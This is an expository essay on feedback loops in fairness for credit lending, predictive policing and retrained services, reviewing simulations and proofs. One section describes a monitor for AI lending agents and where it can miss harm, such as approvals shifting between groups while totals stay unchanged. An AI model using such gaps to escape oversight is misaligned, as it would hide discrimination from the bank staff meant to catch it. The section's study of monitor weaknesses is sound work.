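A static fairness rule covers only people who apply. Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, in which application rates depend on the lender's past decisions. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth is derived from a standard dataset of US adults' incomes. The men start $13,200 richer on average.

Eutopia runs in a loop of three blocks. In the decision block, the lender chooses whom to approve. The evaluation block then determines at random who repays. Each person has a fixed chance of default between 5% and 25%, which the lender can't see. If a borrower repays a $30,000 loan, the lender earns $5,400 and the borrower becomes $5,100 richer. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses $30,000 and the borrower's wealth stays the same.

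The social dynamics block updates people's wealth and determines who applies next. The application rate of group $g$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_g(t) = f(\mu_g(t)) + 0.3\sum_{j} e^{-2(t-t_j)}.$$

The base rate, $f$, rises with the group's average wealth, $\mu_g$, relative to the whole population's. A group that is 10% poorer than average has a base rate 20% lower than a group with average wealth. The sum covers the group's past approvals, at times $t_j$. Each approval adds 0.3 to the rate, but only about 14% of this boost remains after two rounds of lending (one unit of time). Refusals don't lower the rate directly, but when the lender keeps refusing a group, the boost from earlier approvals fades and the group falls behind in wealth, so its members apply less often.

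The lender tries to maximize its average profit minus a charge for unfairness:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\text{profit}_t - \gamma\, C_t\right).$$

$C_t$ is the gap to limit, either in wealth or in true positive rates, and γ is a multiplier that sets the size of the charge. Every 200 rounds, the program raises γ if the gap is above a threshold and lowers it if the gap is below. For wealth, the threshold is 12% of the population's average, so a gap of 18% raises γ by 0.05 and a gap of 6% lowers it by 0.05. The charge, unlike a fixed penalty, keeps growing while the lender breaks the limit, up to a cap of 10 set by Palit and colleagues.

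### Limiting the wealth gap or the true positive rate gap

Palit and colleagues trained lenders with different objectives, then ran each lender ten times for 600,000 further rounds. The lenders in this table considered how their decisions would affect later applications.

| Lender's objective | Profit, as a share of the profit-only lender's | Final wealth gap, in thousands of dollars | Men's wealth growth divided by women's |
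|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Limit on the gap in true positive rates | 99% | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Limit on the wealth gap | 17% | 72 | 1.06 |
| Fixed penalty on the wealth gap | 65% | 47 | 1.05 |

The limit on true positive rates made almost no difference. The lender soon met it by approving about 65% of applications from each group, and γ fell to its minimum within the first 40 updates. But the men were richer, so they applied more often, and their loans made them richer still. By the end, men had filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. Men had received 318 loans each on average, compared with 80 for women.

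Under this limit, the lender also never gave a loan to 24% of men and 21% of women. Palit and colleagues tried two other objectives based on true positive rates, one that rewarded the sum of the groups' rates and one that rewarded the lower rate. Across all three, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, which also simulates applicants who can opt out, reports trade-offs between accuracy, retention and long-term fairness that don't appear in static tests.

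Limiting the wealth gap worked much better for borrowers. Everyone got a loan at some point, and men and women received similar numbers of loans. But the lender made only 17% of the maximum profit. It had to keep correcting for the gap because differences in application rates kept reopening it. The multiplier rose to its cap and then swung between its highest and lowest values, so the maximum charge applied about half the time.

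Palit and colleagues' best-known figure, that a lender can close the wealth gap and keep two-thirds of maximum profit, comes from using a fixed penalty, with γ held at 1.87. The lender approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and only about 1% of each group never got a loan. The fixed penalty produced both a smaller gap and more profit, which seems to count against Ramirez and colleagues' case for hard limits. But Palit and colleagues chose 1.87 by looking at how the multipliers had behaved in earlier training runs, and a real lender couldn't do trial runs on its customers.

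The reported gaps also make both methods look more reliable than they were. Men ended up ahead in some runs and women in others, so averaging each group's wealth across runs before comparing the groups partly cancels these differences. For the limit with a changing multiplier, this calculation gives a gap of 72, but the average gap within a single run was 252. The fixed penalty's gap of 47 was calculated in the same way, with a standard deviation of 82 between runs, so its typical gap was probably larger too.

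Even a gap of $47,000 is larger than the initial $13,200. It is small only relative to the growth in average wealth, which was roughly $780,000 for men and $750,000 for women. These amounts aren't realistic, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the dollar values. Women's wealth grew about twice as fast under the fixed penalty as when a lender approved everyone.

A lender that refused every application left the wealth gap unchanged at $13,200, smaller than the gap for any lender in the table. Limiting the gap therefore doesn't by itself protect access to credit. The form of the limit also matters. When Palit and colleagues rewarded the poorer group's wealth instead of penalizing the gap, women overtook men and became about $3.1 million richer on average.

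The larger problem is that Eutopia assumes borrowers lose nothing when they default, so an extra loan can only make a borrower richer or leave her as she was. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, lending too freely harms a group because defaults lower its scores. Eutopia's assumption makes a limit on the wealth gap look safer than it would be for real borrowers, because a default can damage their credit records.

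### Finding the choices that matter most

Eutopia's main results compare lenders in one simulated world, whereas *FairSense* varies the world along with the lender. It tested 768 combinations of five settings: two lending policies (profit maximization and equal true positive rates), eight values for the bank's loss on a default, four sizes of score increase after repayment, four sizes of decrease after default, and three ways of drawing these changes at random. It simulated each combination repeatedly until the average result was stable, for a total of 6,844 simulated histories. In about 17% of the combinations, the gap in approval rates grew by at least 10 percentage points on average.

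The developers then used regression to find out which settings drove the increase:

$$y = \sum_i \beta_i p_i + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,p_i p_j + \text{error}.$$

Here $y$ is the largest increase in the gap, each $p_i$ is a setting, and the second sum captures how the effect of one setting depends on another. The choice of lending policy explained about 76% of the variation. The bank's loss on a default explained about 9%, and the interaction between that loss and the lending policy explained another 9%. The number of credit-score points a borrower loses after a default explained only 1.4%. A bank that trusted this model should spend more time choosing the policy than working out exactly how a default affects credit scores.

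Profit maximization was the fairer policy by this measure, as in D'Amour and colleagues' simulations. But *FairSense* measures how much the gap grows from each policy's own starting point, so a policy with a large but stable gap can score better than one whose gap starts small and grows. When the developers measured the gap in credit scores instead, they found a conflict between fairness and profit.

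Simulating all 768 combinations took 2.3 hours, and a carefully chosen sample of 135 gave nearly the same ranking of settings in 24 minutes. This kind of analysis is quick enough that a regulator could reasonably ask a lender to do it before deployment.

### When every component passes its check

The simulations so far treat the lender as a single decision maker. Banks are starting to divide lending decisions among several models or AI agents, and they usually test each one separately. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the Spanish banking group Santander's AI lab, proves that approval rates can diverge between groups even when every component passes its own check.

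Their proof uses two groups with the same true ability to repay. One group has "thin files", meaning short credit histories, so its members' ability is harder to estimate. Each component $i$ subtracts a margin for uncertainty from its estimate:

$$\hat r_i = \mu_i(x) - \lambda_i s_g + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $\mu_i(x)$ is the estimate for an applicant with features $x$, $s_g$ is the uncertainty for group $g$, $\lambda_i$ is how cautious the component is, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. The component approves anyone whose final score $\hat r_i$ is above a cutoff, so it always passes its check, which requires that two applicants with the same final score get the same decision.

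Suppose estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups and the cutoff is 50. If the component subtracts 5 points for ordinary files and 15 for thin ones, it approves 45% of applicants with ordinary files and 35% of those with thin files. Any two applicants with the same final score still get the same decision.

The proof is correct but modest, as de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge. It works with one component, so it doesn't depend on interaction between components. An ordinary comparison of group approval rates would also reveal the gap. The proof shows that a per-decision constraint can't replace a static one, but it doesn't yet cover how the gap changes over time.

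The first simulation added feedback by making 200 components more cautious over 400 steps in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without a single failed check. With a control that restricted the most cautious components and corrected the others in proportion to the excess gap, the gap stayed at 5.2 points, just above the chosen limit of 5. But the control measured the true gap exactly and could act on it immediately, whereas a real bank would have noisy or missing data about group membership. The simulation also didn't measure how much profit the control would cost.

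To detect problems earlier, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the observed pattern of decisions with the pattern the bank expected:

$$M_2 = 1 - \frac{D_{JS}(P_{\text{observed}}, P_{\text{expected}})}{\log 2}.$$

$D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two distributions are. $M_2$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't overlap. If a bank expected to approve 60% of applicants but approved 40%, $M_2$ would fall only to about 0.97, so the bank would have to set its alarm threshold carefully. If the overall approval rate stayed at 60% while approvals shifted from thin-file applicants to others, $M_2$ would stay at 1 unless the bank tracked the groups separately. The researchers acknowledge that the monitor can miss such harms.

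The researchers tested the monitor in a second simulation, which had eight types of action, one of them prohibited. $M_2$ gave a median of 65 steps' warning before the prohibited action became too common, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only that action. Both had a false alarm rate of at most 5%. However, the researchers had programmed the permitted actions to change first, so $M_2$ could detect a change before the other monitor had anything to count. This test didn't simulate loans or measure what happened to borrowers.

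De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues don't claim that their system works in a real bank. They propose field trials with outside academic partners who can publish whatever they find, partly because a bank that evaluates its own controls has an incentive to conclude that they work.

### What a simulation can certify

A simulation can refute a general claim by producing one counterexample. For instance, one plausible simulated population in which equal true positive rates widen a gap in credit scores refutes the claim that they never do. Using a simulation to show that a rule is safe is much harder, because real borrowers may not respond as the simulated ones do.

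Sensitivity analysis addresses part of this objection. If a result holds for every plausible value of an unknown quantity, nobody has to know the true value. In *FairSense*, for example, varying the score drop after a default from 16 to 40 points barely affected the growth of the approval gap. That finding applies only to the range tested, and the drop could matter more over a wider range.

Palit and colleagues varied how strongly the population responds, meaning both how much an approval boosts applications and how much wealth a repaid loan adds. Under the wealth limit with a changing multiplier, halving the response cut the average gap from 252 to 96. Doubling it raised the gap to 1,201, with a standard deviation almost as large, because the lender controlled the gap in some runs and lost control in others. A regulator would therefore need to measure how strongly people respond before approving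 this lender.

Varying a model's settings can't show the effect of a process that the model leaves out. None of the settings varied in *FairSense* lets refusals discourage future applications, and none in Palit and colleagues' tests makes a default reduce a borrower's wealth. In *FairSense*, profit maximization was much fairer than equalizing true positive rates, but in Eutopia it left a slightly larger wealth gap. These omissions probably help explain the disagreement, though the two simulations also measure different gaps. A bank that ran only one of them could test every setting and never learn that its conclusion depended on the choice of model.

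Agreement between simulations can also be weak evidence. *FairSense* supports its lending results by noting that Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but both studies used the same credit data, and *FairSense* took its assumptions about borrowers partly from Liu and colleagues' work. *FairSense* acknowledges that its simulation has not been validated against the real world and recommends checking its assumptions against new data after deployment.

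A bank could easily run some of these checks, such as recording how often refused applicants apply again and whether applications from a group fall after a run of refusals, as they do in Eutopia. Its records wouldn't show whether people who stopped applying had given up on credit or borrowed elsewhere, so a regulator would need data from several lenders to tell.

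## Predictive policing: patrols that generate their own evidence

Police records include only the crimes that officers found or someone reported. Place-based predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will happen, and police send patrols there. The patrols find crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which raises the next forecast for the same area. Each patrol looks reasonable because it goes where recorded crime is high, but over time the records can come to depend more on where police have patrolled than on where crime happens.

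### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, looked for this loop in drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

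Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large US vendor, on the police data for every day of 2011. It adapts a model of earthquakes, in which each recorded crime raises the risk of aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i<t}\theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of earlier recorded crimes, θ is the number of further crimes each one triggers, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula does not account for how often police patrolled the area. In the simulation, the algorithm targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups.

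So far, the forecast had only carried over old bias, without any feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then estimated a growing probability that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

The 20% is an assumption, and The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol says it doesn't use drug offenses or arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replied to critics that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. If police find extra crime where the algorithm sends them, even data that start out representative will stop being so.

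### Why the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that color.
2. She finds an incident with probability $a$ if she is in A, or $b$ if she is in B.
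3. If she finds one, she adds another ball of the same color.

The share of red balls, $p$, is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that she goes there tomorrow.

Even when the two areas have equal crime, this process does not settle on an equal split of patrols. The long-run split is random, with odds that depend on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

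When the areas differ, new records arrive in the ratio $pa$ to $(1-p)b$, and A's share of them is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The denominator is the officer's average chance of finding an incident. If $a$ is greater than $b$, then $a$ is also greater than this average, so A's share of new records is greater than $p$. This holds for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so $p$ keeps rising toward 1.

Suppose $a$ is 0.11 and $b$ is 0.10. If the officer splits her time equally, A supplies 52.4% of new records, which matches its share of the crime. But once she gives A 52.4% of her patrols, it supplies 54.8% of new records. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run she stops going to B, even though $a$ and $b$ differ by only one percentage point.

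The shift toward A can be very slow, however. If both areas start with the same number of records and grow at their expected rates, B's records would have to multiply about 3.5 billion times before A held 90% of the total. If $a$ were 0.20, B's records would only have to multiply by nine. The shift is faster in software that discards old records, because they don't outweigh new ones. But the proof alone doesn't show that a small difference in crime would matter within a city's planning horizon.

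### Correcting the records for the system's own choices

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the incidents that patrols find. The officer keeps an incident from A with probability $1-p$ and one from B with probability $p$, so the more likely she was to patrol an area, the less likely she is to keep what she found there. New records then arrive in the ratio

$$pa(1-p) : (1-p)bp = a : b.$$

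The patrol probabilities cancel. A supplies 52.4% of new records however the officer divides her time, and patrols settle near 52% and 48%.

Suppose she has spent 900 of the last 1,000 days in A and the other 100 in B. She will have found about 99 incidents in A and 10 in B, which makes A look ten times as bad. If she keeps a tenth of the incidents from A and nine tenths of those from B, she has 9.9 and 9, which is the correct ratio, but this throws away 83% of her data. She could instead keep all of it and divide each count by the chance of patrolling that area, which gives 110 and 100. ELF's importance weighting corrects a bank's records on the same principle.

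A rule about single records thus enforces an aggregate property, namely that each area gets patrols in proportion to its crime. This is possible because patrols in the model affect only how much crime is recorded, not how much occurs. Since the software sets the probability of each patrol, it can calculate the exact correction needed. A lender trying to control a wealth gap can't do this, because the gap depends on how borrowers respond.

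The rule still isn't a per-decision constraint in the usual sense. An auditor looking at one discarded record couldn't tell whether the officer was right to discard it without knowing that day's $p$, which depends on all the earlier records.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, first to the runner-up and then to a randomly chosen area with only 7. They ran each simulation 1,000 times for 1,000 days, and each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. All patrols ended up in the top area without the correction, but settled near the correct shares with it.

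Most police data also include incidents that residents report, and these arrive wherever the officer is. If reports are accurate and count as much as patrol finds, the long-run share of patrols in A, $x$, solves

$$(a-b)x^2 + 2bx = a.$$

The last column of this table comes from that formula.

| Areas | A's share of crime | A's patrols, using patrol finds only | A's patrols, using finds and reports equally |
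|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (0.11 and 0.10) | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Oakland's top area and the runner-up | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's top area and the random area | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

Residents' reports shrink the distortion from a total loss of patrols in B to a few percentage points, but as Ensign and colleagues emphasize, they don't remove it. Filtering the incidents that patrols find removes the rest.

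The filter also works without access to the forecasting software's code, because it changes only the data that go in. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm in one-year simulations, the predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the correct shares. Without the filter, they varied wildly from run to run and didn't converge to those shares.

### Unknown patrol probabilities

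To apply the filter, a police force has to know how likely it was to patrol each area. Ensign and colleagues had the officer choose an area at random in proportion to the forecasts, but PredPol's product doesn't work that way. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) describes a large US jurisdiction where the software marked the 24 riskiest boxes in each district, each 500 feet square, for every shift. If police always patrolled those boxes and no others, the filter would discard everything they found there, and they would find nothing elsewhere. To use the filter, a force would have to randomize some patrols. It would also have to track where officers went, since those in Jabri's jurisdiction visited the boxes only between calls.

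Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, consider it unclear whether the correction applies to modern systems, which also use inputs such as weather, holidays and the locations of liquor stores. Two of the five researchers work for SoundThinking, which sells one of these systems, ResourceRouter. Patrols don't generate inputs like weather data, so those inputs don't need the correction, but any data on crimes found by patrols still would. ResourceRouter also limits the concentration of patrols directly, with a 15-minute timer for each patrol area and a block on returning too soon. These limits don't require an estimate of crime rates, but they don't make patrols proportional to crime.

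### When patrols change crime

The assumption of fixed crime rates is probably wrong for many offenses. In November 2019, the jurisdiction Jabri studied added two types of burglary to its forecasts. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that police had been told to patrol with similar ones that they hadn't. Patrols prevented roughly 3 serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, and arrests became more racially unequal. Whether patrols raise or lower the recorded crime that feeds back into the software therefore depends on which crimes it counts.

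Deterrence can keep the urn model from sending ever more patrols to one area. Suppose that patrolling an area every day would halve its crime, and patrolling it half the time would cut crime by a quarter. With starting rates of 11% in A and 10% in B, the officer finds the same amount of crime per visit in both areas when A gets 57% of patrols. If she goes to A more often than that, she finds more per visit in B, and the forecasts shift patrols back toward B without any correction.

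A real effect of this size is plausible in some places. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) cites Weisburd's research on Dallas patrol cars, in which a 10% fall in police presence led to a 7% rise in crime. But deterrence can make crime rise and fall in cycles when the data arrive late. This happens in the burglary model of *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026), where police suppress one hot spot and get to the next one too late.

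### Crimes that nobody reports

A police force could avoid the feedback loop in its records by using only residents' reports and leaving out crimes that patrols find. This would discard little data, at least for some crimes. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%.

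But residents don't report crime equally everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on reported crimes alone. On average, it predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported crimes, but 126% in Kennedy, where 28% did.

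No feedback was involved, so Ensign and colleagues' filter wouldn't help. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate, which brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number. The adjusted hot spots were still often in the wrong square kilometers within a district, because the survey couldn't show where the unreported crimes had happened. Most cities don't have a survey this detailed.

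### Is the software worse than what it replaces?

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) fed a PredPol-type model completely random crimes, and feedback still produced hot spots. They attribute this to the choice of model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) disagree, noting that the hot spots disappeared when Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback and that limited police numbers may have helped create them.

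Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with older hot-spot maps, which smooth past crimes, in 300-day simulations of Baltimore. They tested eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any. PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven settings and spread police most evenly across neighborhoods in six. But its distribution of police became less even over time in all eight. The same happened in six settings with maps based on the last month of crime, and in three with maps based on a longer history. A city that dropped the software and went back to monthly maps would probably still have a feedback loop.

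The direction of the racial bias also changed with the data. PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, and mostly toward white ones when it used records of all crimes. Semsar and colleagues assumed that patrols don't deter crime and that residents of every neighborhood report it equally often, so these results don't predict what would happen in Baltimore. They are still a good reason for a city to test the combination of software and data it plans to use.

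Few forces have much evidence of this kind. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) notes that Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, and that only six of 161 studies of predictive policing met the strongest standard of evidence. Police use of AI in the United States is nevertheless growing faster than the rules for it, according to Watford's *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (2026). Dubai police use AI maps to guide patrols in real time, according to Ali's *Dubai Police's AI maps track emergencies and guide patrols in real time* (November 2026). *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study of where to set limits on police AI, includes a West Midlands Police model for predicting knife crime among its examples and lists feedback loops as a risk of such systems.

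## Retrained services: keeping a limit true after people respond

Unlike residents of a patrolled neighborhood, people who dislike an app can stop using it. The company then has no data from them when it trains its next model. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* that repeated retraining can drive out a whole group this way, even though each new model is the best one for the people who remain.

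Their example fits any service that has to choose one setting for everybody. Suppose a radio app plays all its listeners the same mix of music and talk. Group A makes up 70% of the audience and wants only music, while group B wants only talk. The app picks the share of music, θ, with the lowest average squared error. This turns out to be A's share of the audience, $p$, so the app starts with 70% music. A's loss is $(1-\theta)^2$, or 0.09, and B's is $\theta^2$, or 0.49. The group with the higher loss then shrinks:

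$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\left[\theta_t^2 - (1-\theta_t)^2\right].$$

Because θ equals $p$, this simplifies to

$$p_{t+1} - \tfrac12 = 1.2\left(p_t - \tfrac12\right).$$

The distance between A's share and one half therefore grows by a fifth each round. A's share goes from 0.70 to 0.74, 0.788, 0.846, 0.915 and 0.998, and B disappears in the sixth round. An exactly even split would last, but if A started with 51% of the audience, B would disappear in 22 rounds.

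The app's average loss is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.21 to almost zero as B leaves. A manager who tracked only the average would conclude the app was improving.

Jin and colleagues call this loss of a group "polarization". In research on social media, the word usually refers to people's opinions or their feelings about political opponents, but no listener in the radio example changes her mind.

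Retraining can also hurt a group that never leaves. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, applicants' initial scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those who start at 0.5 or above are qualified. Once the decision maker announces a cutoff θ, members of A raise their scores by 0.2θ and members of B by only 0.01θ, without becoming more qualified. Because A makes up 70% of applicants, each retraining fits the cutoff to A's inflated scores, and the cutoff climbs from 0.5 to 0.625. The final cutoff classifies everyone in A correctly but rejects nearly a quarter of the qualified applicants in B.

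### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues' original theory assumes that the population depends only on the current model. The radio app's audience also depends on who was listening last month. For populations with this kind of memory, Jin and colleagues use the following condition, which guarantees that retraining settles on a single model:

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

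The sensitivity, ε, still bounds how far the population moves when the model changes, and now it also has to bound how much of a difference between two populations remains after a round under the same model. The smoothness, β, bounds how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model. If γ is high, a small change in the data can't move the best model very far.

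The condition comes from comparing two copies of a service that start with different models and different users. Their total difference is the distance between the models plus the distance between the user populations. After one round, the distance between the populations is at most ε times this total. Retraining on these populations produces models that are at most β/γ times as far apart as the populations are. The new total difference is at most ε(1 + β/γ) times the old one. If this factor is 0.6, less than 8% of the initial total difference remains after five rounds.

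A revised version of the paper, by Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026), makes the condition stricter by replacing β/γ with 2β/γ. The radio app meets neither version. If two copies of the app played the same mix, a 10-point difference between their audiences would never shrink, so ε is at least 1. A service that meets the condition is guaranteed to settle, but a service can also settle without meeting it, as the app does, on an audience without B. If a service met the condition, retraining would reach the same model from any starting point, so an early majority couldn't decide the outcome, though the outcome could still be unfair.

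Retraining can settle even when people respond strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. Part of the watch time, $s$, reflects the video's quality. The rest is $k$ times the prediction $h$, because the platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch. If the platform adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, retraining gives

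$$h_{t+1} = \frac{s + k\,h_t}{1+\delta},$$

which settles whenever $k$ is between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$.

Suppose $s$ is 10 minutes and $k$ is 1.5. Without the penalty, predictions that start at 0 rise to 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes and keep growing. With δ = 1, they rise to 5, 8.75 and 11.6 minutes and settle at 20. But when the prediction is 20 minutes, people watch for 40. The penalty stabilizes the predictions by making them half the true watch time for every video, though the platform still ranks the videos correctly.

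The penalty also affects how long people watch. With δ = 2, predictions settle at about 6.7 minutes and actual watch time at 20. A platform that had to keep average watch time under 25 minutes could set δ to at least 1.5, but it would need to know $s$ and $k$ to calculate that value.

### Why common fairness corrections can fail

One common way to correct for unfairness each time the company retrains is to penalize differences between the groups' losses. This penalty can be zero whether the model serves both groups reasonably well or badly. In an example from Jin and colleagues, group A's loss is $(1+\theta)^2$ and group B's is $(1-2\theta)^2$. The penalty is zero at θ = 0, where both losses are 1, and at θ = 2, where both are 9.

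The penalty also rises between those two points, which can make the full objective non-convex, meaning its graph bends downward somewhere. With a penalty weight of 0.6, this happens around θ = 1. A non-convex objective can have two local minima, and a small change in the data can switch which one is lower. The retrained model then jumps to the other minimum, the population responds, and the next model may jump back.

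The example doesn't demonstrate this failure, because its population never responds and there is still only one valley at a weight of 0.6 (a second appears at about 1.9). Jin and colleagues write in the 2026 version only that the penalty may disrupt stability. One of their simulations provides better evidence. In it, users left if the model served them badly, and retraining with this penalty failed to settle.

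Another common method is reweighting, which gives extra weight in training to whichever group has the higher loss. Suppose group A wants a setting of 1, group B wants −1, and A's share of users is $(1+\theta)/2$ when the company chooses setting θ. A starts at 40%. The last model served A worse, so the company trains as if A made up 60% of users and chooses θ = 0.2. This raises A's actual share to 60%. Now B has the higher loss, so the company trains as if B made up 60% and chooses θ = −0.2. A falls back to 40%, and the cycle repeats forever.

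Jin and colleagues present this as a failure of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among populations similar to the current one. But the cycle arises because their calculation takes the weights from the previous model's losses. Under their own definition, the method chooses the model and the weights together, so it would pick θ = 0 here and both groups would stay at 50%. The example is a good reason to avoid correcting for old losses by a large fixed amount, but not to avoid worst-case training.

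### A penalty that lets retraining settle

Jin and colleagues propose penalizing each group's squared loss instead of the difference between groups:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \rho\sum_s p_s\,\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss, $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the loss of group $s$, $p_s$ is its share of the population, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. When the company trains the model, each member of group $s$ in effect counts $1 + 2\rho\mathcal{L}_s$ times. In the radio app's first round, with ρ = 1, a listener in A would count 1.18 times and a listener in B 1.98 times. The square of a convex loss that is never negative is also convex, so any local minimum of the objective is also a global minimum. Because every group's loss adds to the penalty, the company can't reduce the penalty by making the better-served group worse off.

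They also propose two variants. One squares each person's loss instead of each group's, which a company can do without knowing who belongs to which group. The other reweights groups in proportion to their losses in the previous round. In the example where A's share cycled between 40% and 60%, this second variant with ρ = 0.3 would move A's share from 40% to 44.5%, then to 47%, and on toward 50%.

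Retraining with any of these corrections settles if people respond weakly enough, but adding the correction makes that condition stricter. In the 2026 version, when a company fits a single average to values between 0 and 1, the guarantee requires a sensitivity below 1/3 without a penalty and below 1/8 with a squared-loss penalty of strength 1. So a company that finds its service unfair can't keep raising ρ until the problem goes away, because at some point it loses the guarantee that retraining will settle.

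Jin and colleagues prove that a larger ρ never widens the gap in losses at the point where retraining settles. The proof covers the group-level penalty and two groups whose sizes respond to their losses, and it assumes that the majority always has the lower loss. They also show that a small penalty narrows the gap in proportion to the product of the two groups' shares in the population where retraining would settle without the penalty. This product is 0.21 if the shares are 70% and 30%, and about 0.02 if they are 98% and 2%. Other things equal, the same penalty therefore narrows the gap about a tenth as much when retraining would almost eliminate one group.

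In the radio example, the penalty doesn't stop B from disappearing. However large ρ is, the model still plays more music than talk whenever A is the majority, so A always has the lower loss and keeps growing. With ρ = 1, B disappears in the eighth round instead of the sixth. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since the app never met their conditions, but the mechanism fails in the example Jin and colleagues used to motivate it.

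The experiments used populations that are easier to stabilize. In one, 10,000 simulated users belonged to two groups, with target values around 0.3 and 0.7. Each group's share of users in the next round depended half on its current share and half on how its loss compared with the other group's. Neither group could disappear. All three corrections narrowed the gap in losses over 30 rounds, and stronger corrections narrowed it more.

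The charts in the 2026 version suggest that two of the corrections reduced the gap by about 1% or less on real credit records with simulated responses. The variant that squares each person's loss did much better. The corrections also helped a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, although the theory doesn't cover neural networks. But two of the three corrections were unstable at the highest strength in the 2024 tests.

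### From a penalty to a limit

None of these corrections sets a minimum for B's share of the audience. Suppose a regulator required the radio app to keep B at 25% or more. If its operator knew how listeners respond, the app could play 70% music in the first round, which would bring A to 74%. It would then have to cut music to 55%, which would bring A to 75%, and play 50% from then on. Its average loss would be 0.25, a third higher than the 0.1875 it could get by playing the same audience 75% music.

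Anyone who could count listeners by group could check whether the app met this limit. But the app can meet it in every round only if it can predict how listeners will respond. If it estimated the response at half its true strength, the first round would bring A to 78% and break the limit.

Researchers have developed several algorithms for performative prediction with explicit limits. *Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (Yan and Cao, 2023) restricts the model's parameters. *Constrained Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies limits that shift with the decision. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Performative Scenario Optimization* (Zhu and Han, 2026) limit what happens in the distribution that the decision induces.

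| Method | What the limit applies to | What the operator must know | What the method guarantees | Can it break the limit while learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-regret learning | Parameters | The limit, and that data shift in proportion to the parameters | Average violation per round shrinks toward zero | Yes |
| Shifting constraints | Parameters, at a level set by the induced distribution | Bounds on how strongly the data and the limit respond | Settles on a decision that meets the limit it induces | Yes |
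| Performative risk control | Expected loss in the induced distribution | A safe starting point and an upper bound on sensitivity | Every round meets the limit, with a chosen probability | Only with a small, chosen probability |
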